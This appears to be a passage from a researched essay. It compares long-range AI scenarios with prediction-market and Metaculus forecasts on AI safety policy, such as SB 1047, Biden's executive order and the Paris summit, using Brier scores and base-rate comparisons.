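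Detail adds to the problem because a vivid story can seem too likely beforehand and too accurate afterwards. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that professional forecasters rated a break in relations between Washington and Moscow as more likely when it came with a Russian invasion of Poland. The combination can't be more likely than the break alone, but the invasion supplied a reason for the break. Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that after experts worked through scenarios in detail, the probabilities they gave to all the possible outcomes added up to more than 100%.

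Whether Kokotajlo was right about chip controls depends on how his prediction is read. He wrote only that a chip battle was under way in 2024, which is correct as a description of that year but about two years late as a starting date. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right", then immediately lists exceptions, including that the US restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024. He probably meant the starting date, since the controls first appear in his entry for 2024, but a forecasting question would have settled this in advance.

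Kokotajlo's predictions about propaganda are even harder to judge, because the criteria are so loose that the same passage can be counted as a failure, an open question or a success. In his story, AI-driven persuasion and censorship split the internet into separate political territories by 2026. He told Collier that he basically got this wrong, but later in the conversation he allowed that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone being able to see it. A reader argued in a comment under the interview that he was right, because systems that flatter users and choose what they see influence opinion less visibly.

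He also gave a political explanation for the error. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be on the left and willing to moderate content accordingly, and he had assumed that trend would continue. Instead it became "uncool", and some companies went over to Trump. The realignment that helped put safety rules out of favour in Washington therefore also undermined one of his main predictions. His story had included an election, but its outcome changed nothing in the story.

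Scenario planners often prefer to judge scenarios by their effect on the people who use them. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, argued that scenarios were useful only if they changed how managers saw the world. Accuracy hardly matters by that standard, but evidence of such changes is difficult to collect. GO-Science reports that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios and that demand is regular. To show that the scenarios worked, it would need to identify plans that officials changed because of them and find out whether the changes helped.

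Kokotajlo proposed a tougher comparison in the essay itself. He wrote that anyone who used hindsight to fault his judgement should produce their own scenario from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate. The rule is sensible because it stops critics from judging a five-year story by what they learned later. But almost no one can meet it, since very few people wrote anything comparable that year. It also can't settle who better anticipated AI safety rules, because his own scenario contains almost nothing about them.

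## Whether short-range forecasts beat the scenarios

Some forecasters gave probabilities for the three reversals, so their forecasts can be scored. The scenario writers gave none, so their scenarios can't be scored the same way. The forecasters' good scores are weak evidence that they did better, because most came from forecasts made after a speech, an election or a leak had settled much of the question.

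### The forecasts in one table

All three reversals went against safety rules, so the table also includes other AI policy questions, including some whose outcomes favored such rules.

One question, Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023), covered the period up to the end of 2025. It opened the day after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licensing at a Senate hearing. Neither government required a licence. Another was about a New York AI safety bill in 2025, and the table assumes that a signed law counted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one, the RAISE Act, that December. Manifold's *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?* (2025) was about a rule on chip exports that Biden had issued in his last days in office. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

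The two individual estimates for SB 1047 come from *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, the online discussion among large holders on Manifold. The Metaculus averages are estimates from its published scores. The table omits prices that traders clearly set after the outcome was public.

| Event | Forecaster | Date | Horizon | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
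| SB 1047 becomes law | Metaculus, average before Newsom's speech | 6 August–17 September 2024 | 2–8 weeks | About 48% | No | 0.23 |
| | Polymarket, before the speech | 17 September 2024 | 12 days | 46% | No | 0.21 |
| | First large holder | Undated, with prices near even | Weeks | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| | Second large holder | Undated, with prices near even | Weeks | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| | Polymarket, after the speech | 17 September 2024 | 12 days | 20% | No | 0.04 |
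| | Manifold, three-way market | 20 September 2024 | 9 days | 23% | No | 0.05 |
| Biden's order revoked or amended | Metaculus, average before the election | 19 January–5 November 2024 | 11 weeks–12 months | About 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| | Mintz, "likely" | 14 November 2024 | 10 weeks | 55–80% | Yes | 0.04–0.20 |
| | Roberts, "will" | 15 December 2024 | 5 weeks | 95–99% | Yes | 0.003 or less |
| | Metaculus, last forecast | By 20 January 2025 | Days | 88.5% | Yes | 0.01 |
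| US signs the Paris statement | Transformer, "unlikely" | Week before the summit | Days | 20–45% | No | 0.04–0.20 |
| Paris weakens safety commitments | Manifold | Unknown | Unknown | 56% | Disputed | 0.19 or 0.31 |
| Licences for large models before 2026 | Metaculus | October 2024 | 14 months | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| California AI safety law in 2025 | Manifold | 31 January 2025 | 8 months | 51% | Yes | 0.24 |
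| New York AI safety law in 2025 | Manifold | 31 January 2025 | 11 months | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| Federal limits on AI development in 2025 | Manifold | 31 January 2025 | 11 months | 41% | No | 0.17 |
| Biden's chip export rule survives to July 2025 | Manifold | Undated copy | At most 6 months | 66% | No | 0.44 |

On SB 1047 and the executive order, the crowds scored between 0.16 and 0.23 before the decisive public event and 0.05 or lower after it. Hearing from Newsom improved the Polymarket traders' score more in one day than the preceding weeks of argument had.

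The last five rows look much worse. Their average score is 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by saying 50% every time. Most of the poor score comes from the questions on New York and the export rule, where traders underestimated the chances of a state safety law and overestimated the chances that a federal rule would survive. Five questions are too few to show that such markets are useless, but looking only at the last ten days of SB 1047 would make traders seem far better at forecasting AI policy than they were across these questions.

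### Rules that need no expertise

A forecaster who studies AI policy ought to beat someone who follows a simple rule. Four rules are worth trying:

- Say 50% to everything.
- Use the governor's usual veto rate, which was about 15% when SB 1047 was pending and 18% by one count of the end of the 2024 session.
- Believe explicit promises, and say 50% when nobody has made one. Before an election, use the market price of the candidate who made the promise.
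- Give an 80% chance to whichever outcome is worse for AI safety rules.

| Rule | SB 1047 | Order, before the election | Order, after the election | California's 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Veto rate | 0.72 | Does not apply | Does not apply | 0.03, once on Newsom's desk |
| Believe promises | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| Bet against safety rules | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
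| Crowd forecasts | 0.21, then 0.04 after the speech | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.24, eight months ahead |

Assuming that politicians would keep their promises worked well for forecasting the executive order, but it didn't help with SB 1047 because Newsom had promised nothing. Traders could therefore show some skill of their own on the bill. On the evening of 17 September, their forecast differed from both the veto rate and a coin toss.

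Betting against safety rules appears to work very well in the first three columns, but it is the kind of strategy people find by looking at the outcomes. Over the last five rows of the large table, it averages 0.28, the same as the crowds. Anyone using it would have lost heavily in California and New York.

### Using the earliest forecasts

A scenario written three years before Newsom's veto is at an unfair disadvantage against a market price from twelve days before it. Kokotajlo published 37 months before the veto, GO-Science 11 months before, and Aschenbrenner just under four months before. A fairer comparison uses the oldest surviving forecasts.

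No prices seem to be available from the first month of Manifold's SB 1047 market, so the next best source is Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047, the "Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier* (2024), which opened on 6 August and had 116 forecasters. The last forecast shown is 1%, but it was probably made after the veto. The community's Baseline score of 19.9 is more useful because it averages over all 55 days the question was open. It implies that forecasters gave the bill's failure a 57% chance on average.

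That average includes twelve days between Newsom's speech and the veto, and about one day after it. If the community moved to 20% after the speech, as Polymarket's traders did, those twelve days earned a Baseline score of 67.8 each. The final day at 1% earned 98.6. The remaining 42 days must then have averaged

$$\frac{55 \times 19.9 - 12 \times 67.8 - 98.6}{42} \approx 4.3$$

A score of 4.3 corresponds to a 52% chance that the bill would fail, or a 48% chance that it would succeed. So for six weeks the Metaculus forecast was barely different from a 50% guess, and close to Polymarket's odds on the morning of the speech.

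The executive order allows a closer match in forecast horizon. Metaculus forecasts made before the election had an average horizon of about seven months, and Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* seven and a half months before the revocation. He gave no forecast for the order. Treating his silence as a 50% forecast, which may be too generous or too harsh, gives the Metaculus community an advantage over him of 0.09 on the Brier score. The same method gives the community an advantage of 0.02 on SB 1047.

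Those gaps are small, and they are the fairest estimates available of how much better the forecasters did over roughly equal horizons. They do not adjust for an advantage unrelated to judgement. Metaculus opened its question 81 days after Biden signed the order, so its forecasters knew there was an order to revoke, while Kokotajlo and GO-Science did not when they first published.

The licence question comes closest to a scenario's time span, since it covered 31 months. Its forecasters did well, giving a licence requirement only a 10% chance in October 2024. But a low forecast is usually safe on such questions, because most proposed rules do not become law by any given date.

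### Credit for what somebody has already announced

Trump had said that he would revoke the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and when. The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* that the revocation "had been previewed for several months". A forecaster who predicted it during those months was mostly repeating what Trump had already announced.

Meteorologists deal with this problem by comparing a forecaster with a rival who has the same easy information:

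$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's Brier score}}{\text{rival's Brier score}}$$

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the forecast used for comparison, and a negative number means worse. The last Metaculus forecast on the order has a skill of 0.95 against a coin toss, but −4.3 against someone who believed Trump and said 95%. Which comparison is fair depends on what the forecaster should already have known.

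SB 1047 was different because, as Zvi Mowshowitz wrote of Newsom in August 2024, "he's not telling". Polymarket's price after the speech has a skill of 0.81 against the price before it, but that mostly measures the value of hearing Newsom speak. Against a hypothetical newspaper reader who heard the same remarks and guessed a 70% chance of a veto, the skill falls to 0.56, so the traders still deserve some credit.

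For Paris there is even less to hand out, because so much of the summit's plan was public in advance.

Still, forecasters deserve some credit for believing an announcement, because several well-informed people, including those at the Foreign Policy Research Institute and Skadden, didn't. Knowing which public statements to take literally is part of political judgement, though it isn't what most people mean when they praise a forecaster's foresight.

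### What three events can reveal

A forecaster who tosses a coin for each of the three reversals (the veto, the revocation and Paris) has a one-in-eight chance of calling them all correctly. If twenty people do this, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or 93%. That person could truthfully claim to have called all three, and a journalist looking for an expert afterwards could easily find them.

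Even three is too many, because the events were linked. Someone who guessed the election correctly and assumed that Trump would dislike safety rules needed only one more lucky guess, about Newsom. The chance of getting both guesses right is nearer to 25%.

Asking more questions makes it easier to tell skill from luck, but only slowly. On a test of twenty independent yes-or-no questions with a pass mark of fifteen, someone who guesses by tossing a coin passes only 2% of the time, but a forecaster whose true accuracy is 75% still fails 38% of the time. Twenty independent decisions about AI law would take years to accumulate, and by then the forecasters, the platforms and the politicians might all have changed.

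### How well the platforms do on politics

Evidence from elections is more plentiful but mixed. Crane and Strumpf found that Polymarket's traders had the best scores on the 2024 presidential race, while Kalshi's scored worse than a polling site in thinly traded House contests. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of that campaign in *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election* (2025). By their count, 93% of the markets on PredictIt did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

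The two studies can both be right, because an exchange can predict one famous race well and still do badly on its many smaller markets. Clinton and Huang ranked PredictIt above Polymarket even though PredictIt then limited most positions to $850, which is some evidence against the idea that more money brings more accuracy. But the exchanges did not list the same questions, so some of the gap may be because Polymarket's were harder.

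Traders also misjudge how much a piece of news matters. Eben Lazarus, a finance professor at Berkeley, studied betting on basketball games and found that people reacted too strongly to events in the first quarter and too weakly to the last few minutes, when the game was usually decided. He told KQED's *What Can Prediction Markets Tell Us About the California Governor's Race?* (2026) that day-to-day movements in prediction markets should often "be purely ignored". The Metaculus community's 88.5% on the executive order, after an election that had all but settled the question, is consistent with his finding that people react too weakly to late events.

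The same article reports that in March 2026, Kalshi's traders gave Eric Swalwell, then a member of Congress, a 75% chance of winning the race for governor of California. The price dropped almost to zero after women accused him of sexual harassment, and he withdrew. The traders may well have been reasonable in March, since they couldn't account for a story that nobody had published.

White (2025), who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, described how prediction markets reacted to a false rumour in 2025 that Trump had died. Polymarket's price for Trump being the first leader out of power that year rose from about 5% to 8.6%, while Kalshi's price for JD Vance ceasing to be vice president rose from about 6% to above 15%. The contracts were not identical, but the rumour caused most of both movements, and a reader who took the prices at face value would have been considerably more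 alarmed by Kalshi's than by Polymarket's.

Julian Vogel, a finance professor at San José State University, told KQED that a market's prices can reflect the truth only if people who know the truth trade in it. His example was a US soldier charged with using classified information about the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro to make more than $400,000 on Polymarket. The decisions on SB 1047 and the executive order each belonged to one man with a small staff. Perhaps the easiest way to make those prices more accurate would have been to let the staff bet, but most people would think the added accuracy didn't justify that.

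### Longer horizons and fewer traders

Lionel Page and Robert Clemen, in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013), compared a large set of market prices with outcomes. The prices were reasonably well calibrated when a contract was close to expiring, but when expiry was further off, traders underpriced likely events and overpriced unlikely ones.

Part of the reason is that bets tie up money. Suppose an event a year away has a 3% chance of happening, and traders can earn 5% interest elsewhere. A No contract has a 97% chance of paying a dollar, so it is worth only 0.97/1.05, or about 92 cents, today. Traders won't pay more than that, which leaves Yes at about 8 cents and makes the event look more than twice as likely as traders think it is. Metaculus avoids this bias because its forecasters have no money at stake.

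Forecasting far ahead is hard on any platform. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the accuracy of the political experts in Tetlock's long study fell towards chance about five years out. Kokotajlo's story covered five years and GO-Science's scenarios more than six, so a crowd forecasting the same political questions on the day each was published might have done little better.

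Small markets add their own errors. The copy of 20 September 2024 shows Manifold giving SB 942, a California bill on labelling AI-generated content, a 61% chance of becoming law, although Newsom had signed it the day before. Either the listing was slightly out of date or no trader had corrected the price. The undated 66% on the chip export rule came from a market with six traders. A copy saved in August 2025, long after the administration had announced its decision, shows that market at 3% with fourteen traders.

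A single trader can matter in larger markets too. Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, told KQED that it was still unclear how far one trader could move the price with tens of thousands of dollars. Total trading on Kalshi's contract about Biden's order was about that much.

### Forecasts of AI capability

Forecasters did worse on the technology than on the politics, at least in the direction of their errors. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

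The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but his own forecast for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, was also too low. He had predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

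Superforecasters made their reputations largely on political and economic questions, where it is usually right to assume that things will change slowly. That assumption would have helped them on the licence question, but it was wrong for AI capability. Because most of them shared it, averaging their answers could not remove the error. As Malhotra explains, the wisdom of crowds fails when people's mistakes are correlated.

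Scenario writers had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Kokotajlo came close on the size of training runs three years ahead but wrote almost nothing about safety rules. Whether forecasters or scenario writers did better therefore depends a good deal on the subject. In 2021, his essay was a better guide to how large AI models would become than assuming slow change. An election market was much more useful in October 2024 for predicting the fate of Biden's order.

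### What a scenario writer could borrow

The comparison is arguably misconceived, because people can use scenarios to find questions worth asking, and markets can't do that for them. Traders can price only the questions that somebody has written, and there were few good ones about AI policy, especially about Paris. A question writer could have drawn on GO-Science's "Global dissonance" if the office had published it in time.

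The defence is only partial, because the scenario writers also missed the best questions. Neither Kokotajlo nor GO-Science, in its five scenarios, asked whether a safety rule would still be in force in two years, which is an obvious question about any rule. Writing a scenario as a list of questions might have exposed the gap, since a question such as "Will this rule survive the next election?" at least draws the author's attention to the election.

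Precise definitions, like those in Metaculus' question on federal rules in 2026, would also help readers agree on whether a forecast came true. Kokotajlo predicted patchwork, poorly enforced rules on propaganda. He could have predicted instead that by the end of 2026 at least five countries would restrict AI-generated political advertising, and that fewer than half of them would have fined anyone.

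Probabilities from long-range questions could then discipline the plot. In August 2025, Metaculus listed a 35% chance that Washington would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, about 41 months later. If the chance is the same every year, it works out at

$$1 - (1 - 0.35)^{12/41} \approx 12\% \text{ a year}$$

A writer who has Congress impose such checks in 2026 is therefore describing an outcome with roughly a one-in-eight chance. That may be a good choice for a story if the writer tells readers the odds and also sketches what happens if Congress doesn't impose them.

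Scenario writers can't expect a crowd to estimate the probability of every branch. Manifold's *If Harris is elected, will there be an executive order or legislation* was the kind of conditional question they need, but its cash-prize version attracted one trader, and Manifold cancelled it after she lost. People have little reason to trade in conditional markets, because their work earns nothing if the condition fails. For most branches, scenario writers would have to supply the probabilities themselves and accept being scored on them.
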